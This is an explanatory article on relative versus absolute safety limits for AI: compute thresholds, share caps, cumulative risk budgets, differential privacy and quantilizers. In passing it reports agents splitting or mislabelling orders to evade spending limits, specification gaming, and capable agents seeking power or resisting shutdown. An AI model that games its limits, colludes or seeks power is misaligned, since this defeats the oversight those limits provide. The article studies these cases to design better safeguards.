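# Relative and absolute limits in AI safety: when to cap by ratio and when by a fixed amount

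## What makes a limit relative or absolute?

A safety limit on an artificial intelligence (AI) system restricts how much the system, or the company behind it, may do, use or risk. An absolute limit states a fixed amount in some unit, for example $500 or 10^26 arithmetic operations. A relative limit states a ratio to another quantity, for example 15% of a company's computing power. Companies, lawmakers and researchers use both forms. The two can allow the same amount when they are written but different amounts soon after, if that other quantity changes.

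Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, buys supplies for a department with a budget of $10,000 a day. Its owner can set an absolute limit of $500 a day or a relative limit of 5% of the budget. At first, both limits allow the same spending. If the budget doubles to $20,000, the absolute limit still allows $500, but the relative limit allows $1,000. If the budget falls to $1,000, the relative limit allows only $50, while the absolute limit still allows $500, half the budget. Which limit is stricter therefore depends on the size of the budget.

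In symbols, with x for the quantity under control, an absolute limit has the form

x ≤ c

where c is a number in the same unit as x. A relative limit has the form

x ≤ r · B

where r is a ratio and B is the baseline, the quantity to which the limit refers. For the buying agent, c is $500, r is 0.05 and B is the daily budget.

A limit written as a percentage can still be absolute. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation, includes the sample rule that "companies must incur less than 1% existential risk per month", where existential risk means roughly the risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment. This limit is absolute because the 1% is a probability and does not depend on a second quantity that could grow or shrink. The proposal also cites the US Federal Aviation Administration's limit on the chance of a catastrophic failure,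 one in a billion per flight-hour, which is absolute for the same reason.

### Caps and triggers

A limit also needs a consequence. A cap is a threshold that the system or company may not cross, while a trigger is one that starts a duty or a check when crossed. If an agent has a daily spending limit of $500 and the purchasing software refuses anything above it, the limit is a cap. If a manager has to approve the excess instead, the limit is a trigger, and the agent can spend $5,000 in a day if the manager agrees. A percentage can also be either a cap or a trigger.

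*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) observes that recent AI laws impose requirements on models or developers that pass a given threshold, and that policymakers increasingly use development cost and compute as proxies for capability and risk. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers on large amounts of data until it performs well. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Casper and colleagues warn that ambiguities in how to count these operations create loopholes, so even a fixed compute threshold is less definite than it looks. LawAI, a legal research institute, recommends using compute thresholds, alongside exemptions and tiered requirements, as a first filter for deciding which models a policy covers, which does not by itself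 prohibit anything.

Companies also set their own triggers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, concerns a model that the company judged to have met the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its internal safety framework. That judgment brought a requirement for stronger safeguards. A model meets the threshold if, given suitable tools and access, it can find previously unknown security holes in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a human directing each step. The threshold is absolute in that its definition mentions no rival model. But it is also partly relative, because what counts as "well-protected" will change as defenders improve.

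### What the baseline can be

Baselines differ in who can observe them and in how fast they move. Six kinds recur.

- A past date. GHG Protocol's *Mitigation Goal Standard*, an accounting standard for greenhouse-gas targets, gives the example of limiting emissions in 2025 to 5% above those of 2010.
- The current frontier, meaning the most capable models that exist at a given time or, in another usage, the ones that took the most compute to train. A law could cover every model whose training took at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run to date.
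- The system's own previous value. The buying agent's owner might let it spend at most 10% more than it spent the day before.
- The whole of which x is a part. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies put no more than 15% of their computing power into capabilities R&D, the research, training and experiments that make models more capable. A limit of this kind is a share cap.
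- What would have happened without the action. A warehouse robot might answer only for breakages that would not have occurred had it stood still. Applied to the danger from a new model, this gives marginal risk, the risk that the model adds over a stated baseline, as opposed to its total risk.
- A reference policy. A policy, in the technical sense, is the rule, learned or written, that gives the probability of each action or output in each situation; a chatbot's policy gives every possible reply to a question some probability. A reference policy is a trusted or earlier policy that serves as the standard for a new one. Suppose a new chatbot may be at most ten times as likely to give any reply as a predecessor that staff have vetted. If the predecessor would give a certain reply to a question once in a million tries, the new one may give it at most ten times in a million. Such a guarantee is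 a probability-ratio bound.

The two senses of "frontier" can refer to different models, because a developer with better methods can get more capability from fewer operations. A rule that refers to the frontier therefore has to specify which sense applies. Such a rule can also set a distance from the frontier instead of a ratio. Under one option from the AI Futures Project, companies could use AI for AI research only if the model finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. The nine months are fixed, but the rule permits more capable models over time as long as progress continues.

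A share cap differs from the other ratios because x is part of its own baseline. If y is everything else in the whole, the cap is x ≤ r(x + y), or equivalently x ≤ y · r/(1 − r). A 15% cap therefore lets capabilities R&D use up to about 0.18 units of compute for every unit that goes to other uses. A company over the cap can comply by cutting capabilities R&D or by expanding other uses. In Larsen and Dean's example of a company before any restriction, capabilities R&D takes 64% of the compute and serving customers takes 19%, with most of the remainder going to safeguards, other research and idle machines. Since the shares must add up to 100%, setting a minimum for some of them caps the rest. The AI Futures Project takes this approach, suggesting that companies might have to devote at least 70% of their compute to outside customers and at least 25% to safety research whose results they publish,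 which leaves at most 5% for everything else.

A baseline that describes what would have happened otherwise is the hardest to establish, because nobody observes it. GHG Protocol ranks emission goals set against such a baseline as the most challenging to assess. They require a great deal of data, modelling and guesswork about the future, and outsiders may struggle to tell whether the projected emissions were too high from the start. If they were, a country can report a large percentage cut while doing little to reduce emissions.

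### Ratios that do not move

Suppose the buying agent's owner rewrites the second rule as "5% of the budget as it stood on 1 January". The budget that day was $10,000, and nothing later can change that, so the rule is now a fixed limit of $500. In general, if B₀ is the baseline's value on a fixed date, then x ≤ r · B₀ is the same limit as x ≤ c, with c = r · B₀.

In climate accounting, the GHG Protocol notes that people sometimes call percentage cuts against a past year "absolute goals" because they limit emissions themselves, not emissions per unit of output. It adds that a user can convert such a goal into a fixed level by stating the emissions it allows in the target year. Limits can also be set against a forecast, called a baseline scenario. Forecasters fix a static scenario at the outset, so a limit 20% below it is a fixed number of tonnes. They recalculate a dynamic scenario as economic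 output or energy prices change, so the limit changes with each revision. What matters for safety is therefore whether a limit changes after it is set.

Relative and absolute limits differ in effect only when the ratio's denominator changes in a way nobody foresaw. Ellerman and Sue Wing (2003), in *Absolute vs. Intensity-Based Emission Caps*, compared a cap on a country's carbon emissions with a cap on its emissions per unit of gross domestic product (GDP). If policymakers know future GDP, they can set either cap to produce exactly the same emissions. Sue Wing, Ellerman and Song treat this result more formally in *Absolute vs. Intensity Limits for CO2 Emission Control*. In a simulation of Germany in 2010, Ellerman and Sue Wing set both caps to give 215 million tons of carbon if the economy grew by the expected 2.4% a year from 1995. With growth of 3.7%, the fixed cap still allowed 215 million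 tons, while the ratio cap allowed 255 million. With growth of 0.7%, the ratio cap tightened to 171 million tons, while the fixed cap no longer constrained anything because emissions had dropped below it anyway.

They also showed that the two forms are the ends of a scale. In the notation used above, their mixed cap is

x ≤ (1 − η) · c + η · r · B

where η (eta) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the limit follows its baseline. At 0 the limit is absolute and at 1 it is fully relative. With η at one half, the buying agent could spend $750 after the budget doubled and $275 after it collapsed to $1,000.

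Someone with authority can also change a fixed amount. LawAI regards regular updating by a capable body as critical to any policy that has to decide which models it covers. An absolute limit that is revised often may follow the frontier about as closely as a ratio would, but a person has to decide on each change and can decline to make it. Where the baseline moves by calculation, GHG Protocol requires users to state in advance which developments will lead to a recalculation. Otherwise, the party under the limit could argue for a new baseline whenever the old one became restrictive.

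OpenAI's proposal of 30 November 2026 would allow both the baseline and the permitted margin to change. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company wants industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human capabilities. These limits could evolve as human capabilities grow, which would change B, and as safeguards improve, which would change r or whatever margin over human ability replaces it. The first threshold, however, would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggests setting common benchmarks using perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, among other evaluations. Perplexity compares a model's predictions with actual text, so a perplexity threshold could be absolute even though the overall scheme is conceived as relative.

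### Three changes that can undo a limit

A limit can fail even when everyone obeys it if conditions change after it is set, for example through growth in scale. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that notable models use more training compute each year, and that the amount has risen faster than the cost of compute has fallen. A fixed threshold that once covered only a few of the largest models will in time cover ordinary ones too. Growth can also make a percentage limit too loose, since 5% of a very large budget may buy things no one had in mind when 5% seemed modest. Either kind of limit may also permit far more in total once a thousand agents each have their own allowance.

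Only relative limits are exposed to a moving baseline, which can change the limit even when x and its dangers stay the same. This does the most damage when the limited party can move the baseline itself. For example, an agent that persuades the department to ask for a larger budget has raised its own allowance. GHG Protocol guards against this by tying recalculation to exogenous drivers, meaning causes of emissions that the country's own climate measures do not affect. Human ability might not be exogenous as a baseline for AI, because if people become more capable by working with AI systems, better systems would help raise the limit on AI.

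The third change is distribution shift, in which the system meets situations unlike those in which the limit was set, even though x and B may both stay the same. Suppose the owner chose a limit of $500, or 5%, when the agent was buying paper and printer ink, and then has it order laboratory chemicals. The spending looks the same in the accounts, but the possible harm is much greater. A reference policy has the same weakness. Staff who vetted a chatbot on billing questions learned little about how it answers medical questions, and being at most ten times as likely as the vetted model to give a bad answer offers little protection if that model often gives bad answers.

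Neither a fixed amount nor a ratio removes this problem. One remedy, described in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), is to check again whenever conditions change. The company trains its frontier models in sandboxes, sealed computing environments with no live internet access, then lets employees use them for practical work, and later makes them available outside the company. Each move to the next stage requires a safety review, even if every measured quantity is still within its limit.

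## What happens to each kind of limit when quantities grow, shrink or are split?

When a rule limits each step of a process, the total it allows depends on the number of steps. Suppose a quantity starts at 100 and may rise by at most 5% a step, counted from its latest value. After 50 steps it can reach about 1,147. A limit of 5 units a step is equally strict at the start but allows only 350 after 50 steps. In general, n steps can take a starting value x₀ to

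x₀ · (1 + r)^n under a ratio, and x₀ + n · c under a fixed amount.

Both totals can grow without limit if the steps continue indefinitely. A designer who knows the number of steps can calculate the limit for each step from the total allowed. For example, if a quantity starts at 100 and may at most double in 50 steps, each step can add about 1.4%, or 2 units. If nobody knows the number of steps, the total needs its own limit, such as "never above 150". Risk accumulates in the same way if a company accepts a slightly riskier model at each release.

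The difference reverses when a quantity falls. If a company with 100 safety reviewers cuts as many as it is allowed each year, it still has about eight after 50 years under a 5% annual limit, but none after 20 years under a limit of five reviewers a year.

### Many small amounts

An agent with a limit of $100 per purchase cannot spend $990 at once, but it can make ten purchases of $99. Setting the limit at 1% of a $10,000 budget allows the same split. The usual fix is a cumulative budget, which limits total spending rather than each purchase.

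*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) gives an agent a budget for risk. Before each step, the method estimates the step's tail risk, meaning the harm in unusually bad cases, and compares it with the remaining budget. If the estimate is lower, the agent may take the step. If the two are equal, the agent may take the step but must then stop. If the estimate is higher, the method rejects the step, returns the agent to its earlier state and tries a different action.

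A cumulative budget also has to cover every agent that can cause the same kind of loss. Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated 50 purchasing agents, each with a limit of $50,000 per order, at a company that tolerated $250,000 of unrecoverable loss a day. When a price alert gave all of them a reason to buy at once, every order was within its limit, but the loss averaged 2.4 times the company's tolerance. With ten agents the individual limits were enough, but with a thousand the loss reached 48 times the tolerance. A shared budget, checked before each order, kept the loss within the tolerance at every fleet size.

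The shared budget also held up against deliberate splitting. When attackers divided a $1.5 million transfer into small orders, the individual limits let all of it through, but the shared budget stopped it at $459,000, no matter how small the orders were. This total exceeds the $250,000 budget because the budget counts only a cautious estimate of the unrecoverable part of each order, about 52 cents per dollar, rather than the full price.

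This protection also delayed orders. The budget let through all ordinary orders before the price alert but only 14% of the rush that followed, and later orders had to wait until the budget renewed. Doubling the budget allowed more orders but led to losses above the tolerance in up to a third of runs. Because the budget renewed, attackers who spread their orders over three budget periods still completed 72% of their plan.

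A running total also depends on correct entries. When colluding agents passed off nonrefundable transfers as refundable, losses exceeded the tolerance in 77% of runs. Mohammadi set the loss estimates by hand and acknowledges that this makes the safety results optimistic.

### Small and zero baselines

A cap of three times the baseline lets a one-in-a-billion chance of harm rise to three in a billion, and a one-in-ten chance rise to three in ten. Over a million uses, the first increase adds 0.002 expected accidents and the second adds 200,000. If the baseline is above one in three, the cap forbids nothing, because no probability can exceed 1.

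The result also depends on which outcome the rule counts. If a system's success rate falls from 99.9% to 99%, it loses less than 1% of its successes, but its failures become ten times as common.

When the baseline is zero, every multiple of it is zero. A rule that caps each action at three times a trusted system's rate therefore forbids any action the trusted system never takes, including harmless ones.

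Programmers meet this problem when they test whether two numbers are nearly equal. In *PEP 485*, Barker (2015) proposed such a test for Python. It allows a difference of a given percentage, but by that measure no other number is close to zero, so Barker added an optional fixed tolerance. He set its default to zero because he found no value that suited every use. A billionth, for example, may be right for numbers around 1 but is far too large for numbers around a billionth. With a default of zero, a user who needs a fixed tolerance finds out when the first comparison with zero fails, whereas a generous default could let wrong results pass unnoticed. The same reasoning favours a strict default in a safety limit.

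### Denominators that can move

Suppose a company uses 30 of its 100 units of compute for capabilities R&D, and a new rule caps that share at 20%. If its other uses stay at 70 units, it has to cut capabilities R&D to 17.5 units. But it can also comply by keeping all 30 units and expanding its other uses to 120, since 30 is 20% of 150. If the company keeps growing, it can then increase capabilities R&D without exceeding the cap.

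A limit on a ratio can even increase the total it is meant to reduce. Suppose a country burns 60 units of a fuel that emits 10 tons of carbon per unit and 20 units of one that emits 4 tons. It emits 680 tons, an average of 8.5 per unit. Its suppliers could meet a standard of 7 tons per unit by selling 55 units of each fuel, which would reduce sales of the dirtier fuel but raise total emissions to 770 tons.

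Holland, Hughes and Knittel (2009) showed that such a standard in effect taxes fuels above the average and subsidises those below it. In their simulations of American petrol and ethanol, a rise in total emissions was possible but unlikely. Cutting carbon per unit of energy by 10% cost $307 to $2,272 for each ton avoided. Measuring carbon against past energy production, which in effect sets an absolute limit, achieved the same reduction for $60 to $868 a ton.

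A large denominator can also hide a concentrated failure. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) examined attacks on AI agents that fill in the fields of software commands, such as the recipient of a message. With GPT-4o-mini and an overall error limit of 10%, only 2.9% of fields were wrong, but these included every field the attackers targeted. A separate limit for each type of field reduced errors in the targeted fields to zero.

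### Changes of unit

Ratios have an advantage when the unit changes. If the buying agent's company moves its accounts from dollars to yen, 5% of the budget is still the same amount of spending, but someone has to convert the $500 limit. A fixed amount also has to be adjusted for inflation, since at 3% a year, $500 buys about half as much after 24 years.

Measurement errors also cancel out in a ratio, but only if they affect both parts by the same factor. If an auditor counts twice as many operations as a company's computers perform, a 20% share still comes out as 20%. Under a fixed limit of 10^26 operations, the same error would force the company to stop at half that number.

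A ratio also needs a scale with a meaningful zero. Suppose the best model scores 150 on a test and a rule allows new models to score up to 10% more, which is 165. If the test's publisher subtracts 100 from every score, the best model has 50 and the rule allows 55, which is 155 on the old scale. A percentage limit on test scores may therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of scale.

### Combining a ratio and a fixed amount

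A rule can combine the two forms by allowing the smaller of c and r · B, the larger of them, or their sum. For the buying agent, with c at $500 and r at 5%, these rules allow the following spending.

| Daily budget | Fixed amount | 5% of budget | Smaller of the two | Larger of the two | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $500 | $0 | $0 | $500 | $500 |
| $1,000 | $500 | $50 | $50 | $500 | $550 |
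| $10,000 | $500 | $500 | $500 | $500 | $1,000 |
| $100,000 | $500 | $5,000 | $500 | $5,000 | $5,500 |

Under the smaller-of rule, the agent has to respect both limits. It can spend no more than $500 however large the budget becomes, and nothing when the budget is zero. The larger-of rule lets the agent keep working at a zero budget but sets no ceiling on spending as the budget grows. The smaller-of rule therefore suits a harm that is unacceptable above some fixed size, while the larger-of rule suits cases where small amounts do not matter.

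The sum behaves much like the larger-of rule, except where c and r · B are similar in size and it allows about twice as much as either. Barker rejected the sum for this reason, although NumPy, a widely used Python library, adds its two tolerances. He also warned that when the numbers are small, the fixed part can far exceed the ratio part without the user noticing. Ellerman and Sue Wing's mixed emissions cap avoids the doubling because its weights add up to 1, so it stays between the fixed amount and the ratio.

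### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a limit of the ratio-plus-constant form with a well-developed mathematical theory. It restricts how much the published results of an analysis can reveal about any one person in the data. NIST, the American standards institute, reports that large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have used it successfully. Let P(S) be the probability that the result falls in some set S when the data include a person's record, and P′(S) the probability when they do not. For every such set,

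P(S) ≤ e^ε · P′(S) + δ

and the same has to hold with P and P′ exchanged. Here e is about 2.718, and the designer chooses ε (epsilon) and δ (delta). In the notation used so far, r is e^ε, B is P′(S) and c is δ.

The ratio term limits how much more likely one person's record can make any result. The ratio is about 1.11 when ε is 0.1 and about 7.4 when ε is 2. If a result could never occur without that person's record, the ratio term alone would forbid it, but the constant δ allows it a small probability.

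That probability has to be very small when the data cover many people. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) warns that a δ of about 1/n, where n is the number of people, would allow a few complete records to be published. For example, if a program picks one person at random from a million and publishes their file, each person has only a one-in-a-million chance of being exposed. The program therefore meets the limit with δ set to one in a million, even though someone always loses their privacy.

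*VaultGemma* (Google's VaultGemma Team, 2025) describes a language model with one billion parameters trained under this kind of limit. The team set ε at 2 and δ at about 1.1 in ten billion for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (word fragments). Training caps each sequence's influence on each update at a fixed amount, then adds random noise. This absolute limit on every step, together with the noise, produces a largely relative guarantee about the finished model.

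The team gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages, and it did not reproduce the next 50 tokens of any of them, even approximately. Earlier Gemma models without the protection did so at detectable rates. The protected model performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, it scored 11, while an unprotected model of the same size scored 40.

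The guarantee also weakens when the same text appears more than once, because each copy counts as a separate sequence. The VaultGemma Team notes that training could include a document up to seven times. For seven copies of one sequence, ε rises from 2 to 14, and the ratio from 7.4 to about 1.2 million. This worst-case bound does not mean that the model leaks such text, but a ratio that large guarantees little.

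Repeated use of the same data has a similar effect. *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2015) sets out the basic composition theorem, which states that if k analyses each meet the limit with ε and δ, together they meet it with kε and kδ. Adding the epsilons multiplies the ratios. A ratio of 1.05 corresponds to an ε of about 0.049, so 50 such analyses have a total ε of 2.44 and a ratio of 11.5, the same factor that took 100 to 1,147. The deltas only add up, so a δ of one in a million becomes 50 in a million.

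A more advanced theorem gives a better bound for long series of analyses. It replaces kε with

√(2k · ln(1/δ′)) · ε + kε(e^ε − 1)

in exchange for an additional δ′ in the constant. For 1,000 analyses with a ratio of 1.05 each and δ′ at one in a million, the total ε is about 10.5 instead of 48.8. The corresponding ratio is still about 38,000, so the better theorem slows the compounding but does not stop it.

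Designers therefore treat ε as a cumulative budget. *Every Query Counts* (2020) explains that a system answers no further questions once the budget is used up. When each analysis covers a separate group of people, the ε for the whole is the largest individual ε, not the sum.

Splitting the budget among users of the data raises the same problem as the 50 purchasing agents. A draft web standard for measuring whether adverts lead to purchases gives each advertiser its own privacy budget. Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Big Bird* that one advertiser can learn more than its budget allows, even if advertisers do not cooperate. For example, a shoe seller's past results affect its bids for advertising space. Those bids affect what readers see and buy, and the purchases become data for a hat seller.

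A budget shared by all advertisers restores the guarantee, but an attacker could exhaust it by registering many fake websites. Tholoniat and colleagues therefore limit how much of the budget websites can use for each genuine user action, so adding websites helps the attacker little. The draft standard has adopted their method.

The table below compares the limits when applied to single steps or actions. An agent can evade any of them by splitting a large action into small ones, unless a cumulative budget limits the total.

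| Form of limit | Over many steps | If the baseline is near zero | If the baseline grows | If the limited party can move the baseline | If the unit changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount | Total adds up | May exceed the whole baseline | May become too strict | No effect | Needs conversion |
| Ratio | Total compounds if the baseline is the latest value | Forbids almost everything | Allows ever more | Party can loosen the limit | No effect if zero stays the same |
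| Share cap | Capped part can grow with the whole | Forbids almost everything | Allows ever more | Party can comply by enlarging other uses | No effect if zero stays the same |
| Smaller of the two | Each step adds at most the fixed amount | Forbids almost everything | Stays at the fixed amount | Party can loosen it only up to the fixed amount | Fixed part needs conversion |
| Larger of the two | Compounds once the ratio exceeds the fixed amount | Allows the fixed amount | Allows ever more | Party can loosen the limit | Fixed part needs conversion |
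| Ratio plus constant | Ratio compounds and constant adds up | Allows about the constant | Allows ever more | Party can loosen the limit | Constant needs conversion |

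## Is an AI safe if it may make no act much likelier than a trusted source would?

Differential privacy compares a model with one that never saw a given person's record. A similar rule can limit an AI agent's actions by comparing the agent with a trusted source, such as experienced staff or an older model that they have checked. The agent may make no action more than, say, 100 times as likely as the source would. This limit on the probability ratio offers real protection only if the source seldom does harm and the comparison covers all the steps that lead to the harm.

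### How a quantilizer works

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, proposed such an agent in *Quantilizers* (2016) as an alternative to the expected utility maximizer. A maximizer gives every outcome a score, called its utility, and always takes the action with the highest average score. It becomes dangerous when the score leaves out something people care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, gives the example of a maximizer that has to make money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash.

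A quantilizer uses the same scores but does not insist on the best action. It chooses in four steps.

1. It starts from a reference policy, which gives each available action a probability.
2. It ranks the actions by expected utility.
3. It goes down the ranking from the top until the actions it has passed make up a fraction q of the reference policy's probability.
4. It picks one of these actions at random, in proportion to their reference probabilities.

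Suppose the buying agent can place 1,000 different orders, and the human buyer it replaces would be equally likely to place any of them. The agent scores orders by the money they save. With q at 0.01, it keeps the ten best orders and places each with a probability of 10%, which is 100 times the human's 0.1%. If the order with the highest score is a fraud, in which the company takes delivery and never pays, a maximizer always places it, the human places it once in 1,000 times, and the quantilizer places it once in ten.

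Carey (2019) points out in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that imitation and maximizing are the two ends of this scale. When q is 1, the agent copies the reference policy exactly. As q approaches zero, the agent comes closer to always taking the best action the reference policy ever takes. Whatever the value of q, the agent never takes an action that has zero probability under the reference policy.

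### Where the factor of 1/q comes from

Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the reference policy and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The actions that the quantilizer keeps have a total reference probability of q. Their new probabilities have to add up to 1, so each grows by a factor of 1/q. If the cut falls in the middle of an action, that action gets only what is left over, which is less. All other actions get zero. For every action, therefore,

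Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let C(a) be the cost of each action, in any unit, and assume that it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by C(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a) · C(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · C(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the right side is the reference policy's expected cost multiplied by 1/q. The argument works for any cost C that is never negative, including harms the designer did not think of, so nobody has to know what C is.

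If C is 1 for harmful actions and 0 for all others, the bound on expected cost is a bound on the probability of harm. If the reference policy does harm one time in a million, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 does harm at most one time in 10,000. But the bound rules out nothing once the reference policy's rate of harm reaches q. With q still at 0.01, a reference policy that does harm 2% of the time gives a bound of 200%, and the top 1% may consist entirely of harmful actions, in which case the quantilizer would do harm every time.

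The condition that costs are never negative matters too. Suppose half of the human buyer's orders do $100 of hidden harm, for example by straining relations with a supplier, and the other half do $100 of hidden good. The average hidden cost is zero, so a limit of 100 times that average is also zero. But if the ten orders with the highest scores all come from the harmful half, the quantilizer does $100 of harm with every order.

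In such cases, Carey found that a weaker guarantee still holds if the hidden good an action can do has an upper limit. With q at 0.01, each dollar of possible hidden good adds $99 to the loss the bound allows. If neither the hidden good nor the hidden harm has a limit, only exact imitation has any guarantee. If the harm has a limit but the good does not, the best guarantee comes from either imitating or maximizing, never from anything in between.

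A quantilizer gets as much utility as the ratio limit permits. The agent can give each action at most 1/q times its reference probability, and its probabilities must sum to 1. It does best by giving the highest-ranked action as much probability as allowed, then the next, and so on until the total reaches 1. By then it has covered the top fraction q of the reference distribution, so it is a quantilizer. *when to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, credits this result to Taylor as well.

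Carey also tried the method on three games in which the score the agent received did not match the real aim. In one, a simulated robot had to hop forward without falling, but the score rewarded it for leaning forward. The agent that maximized this score leaned over and fell. In all three games, the quantilizers did better at the real aim than the maximizers. In the hopping game, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 also clearly beat an agent that copied all of the human play, but in the other two games, a driving task and video pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than that agent.

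Pinball was the only game of the three to which the guarantee applied, so the theory did not predict where the method would work best. This may be partly because the tested agents only approximated quantilizers. They used a neural network trained to imitate the best of a few hundred or a few thousand recorded games. The inequality above holds for an exact quantilizer, but not necessarily for a network trained to resemble one.

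### Satisficers

A satisficer, an older idea for restraining an agent, accepts any action whose utility is above a fixed level. MIRI describes quantilization as a way to make this idea precise, but the two rules behave differently because the satisficer's limit is absolute.

Suppose a satisficing buyer picks at random among the orders that save at least $50. On an ordinary day, 200 of the 1,000 orders qualify, including the fraud, so the satisficer places the fraudulent order 0.5% of the time, compared with 10% for the quantilizer. If prices then rise until no honest order saves $50, the satisficer places the fraudulent order every time, while the quantilizer still places it 10% of the time.

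The quantilizer uses only the ranking of the actions, so its behaviour stays the same if the company starts to record savings in cents. The satisficer's threshold of 50 would then mean 50 cents, and almost every order would pass until somebody corrected it. However, a fixed threshold can reject every order. On a day when all of them would lose money, the satisficer buys nothing, while the quantilizer places one of the ten least bad orders unless buying nothing is among its options.

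A well-known objection to satisficers is that one could build a maximizer and rely on it, since a maximizer would easily reach the required level. MIRI argues that a quantilizer can avoid this. If the reference policy almost never hands its decisions to a maximizer, the quantilizer can do so only rarely, however much utility it expects from the result.

### Ten steps instead of one

So far the agent has made a single choice, but most agents take many steps, so it matters whether the limit applies to each step or to the whole plan. Suppose a plan has ten steps, and the reference policy would take each of them with a probability of 1%. It would carry out the whole plan about once in 10^20 tries. Now suppose an agent quantilizes each step separately, with q at 0.01. If the plan's action makes up the entire top 1% at every step, the agent takes all ten steps with certainty. Each step is 100 times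 likelier than under the reference policy, which is within the limit, but the whole plan is 100^10, or 10^20, times likelier.

If an agent ranks whole plans and picks from the top 1%, it can make any plan at most 100 times as likely as the trusted source would. A designer could keep the same overall limit if the agent chose step by step, but it would have to pick from a much larger top fraction each time.

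| Number of steps | Factor if the agent quantilizes whole plans, q = 0.01 | Factor if it quantilizes each step, q = 0.01 | q per step that keeps the overall factor at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 100 | 10^20 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 100 | 10^200 | 0.955 |

With a hundred steps, the agent could discard only the worst 4.5% of its options at each step, so it would act almost exactly like the reference policy.

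Quantilizing whole plans is harder, because it needs a reference policy for complete plans, including what to do when something goes wrong on the way. It also leaves open where a plan ends. An agent that makes a new plan every morning stays within the factor of 100 each day, but if the harm builds up across days, as with a series of small transfers, the daily factors multiply just as the per-step factors did.

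The factors do not always multiply. If the harm from each step is independent of the other steps, the expected harms add up. Ten such steps do at most 100 times the expected harm they would do under the reference policy. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and later work has relied on this kind of independence to improve on them. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, a post on the Alignment Forum, extends the method to Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of decisions in many steps. It assumes cost independence, roughly that the harm from one step does not depend on the rest. It also gives an efficient algorithm, so computation need not be the obstacle. The assumption is more of a problem, because a patient attacker or a badly designed agent would do harm through combinations of steps that look harmless one by one.

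### How trustworthy is the reference policy?

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, explains the appeal of quantilizers with a heap of apples. If only one apple in a large heap is rotten, a person who picks at random will very probably get a good one without inspecting each apple. Someone who searches for the most extreme apple may end up choosing from only bad ones. The overview leaves open the question of where a trusted distribution would come from.

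Distribution shift can remove the guarantee without warning. If the orders change from printer ink to laboratory chemicals and the human buyer's rate of harm rises from one in a million to 2%, the quantilizer's calculations would not show that its bound no longer guarantees anything.

Even under familiar conditions, a rate of one in a million is hard to establish. To be 95% sure that the reference policy does harm less often than that, a tester would have to watch about three million actions without seeing a harmful one. Few companies have records that long with every action checked, so people would have to estimate the policy's safety from much less evidence. The bound multiplies any error in that estimate by 1/q.

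The ratio alone does not show how much harm is acceptable, so a person has to set an absolute limit, t, before choosing q. If the reference policy does harm at a rate h and the owner can accept a rate of at most t, then q has to be at least h/t. With h at one in a million and t at one in 10,000, q can be as low as 0.01. With h at one in 1,000 and the same t, q would have to be at least 10, which is impossible, and even an exact copy of the reference policy would be too dangerous. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which studies agents whose reward signal is faulty, takes the cut-off of its quantilizing agent as given and lists as an open problem whether an agent could adjust the cut-off as it gains experience.

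### Do quantilizers seek power?

Many researchers worry that capable agents will tend to acquire resources and resist being switched off, because both are useful for almost any goal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives reasons to doubt that a less extreme way of choosing actions would remove this tendency.

Turner and Tadepalli use Pac-Man as an illustration. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach a cherry or an apple. Suppose the agent values one of these three outcomes at 10, another at 5 and the third at 0. There are six ways to assign the values. A maximizer walks into the ghost under two of them and stays alive under the other four, because two of the three outcomes require staying alive. Turner and Tadepalli count an agent as seeking power when it moves to positions from which it can reach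 many outcomes.

Their theorem extends this counting to agents that do not maximize. Suppose an agent's choice depends on an adjustable setting, such as its goal. Suppose also that swapping values around in any setting that leads to the smaller group of outcomes can produce n different settings that lead to the larger group, and that no two of the original settings produce the same one. Then at least n times as many settings lead to the larger group as to the smaller one. Turner and Tadepalli call such agents retargetable. They include agents that choose completely at random, but not an agent that makes the same choice whatever its goal.

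*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which develops the same theory, includes among its cases a quantilizer whose reference policy gives every option the same probability. In the Pac-Man example, optimizing less does not make this quantilizer more inclined to give up its options. With q at one third, it keeps only the best outcome and behaves like a maximizer. With q at two thirds, it keeps the best two and chooses between them with equal probability. It then never prefers the ghost to the fruit, because the two are equally likely under four of the six assignments and it always survives under the other two.

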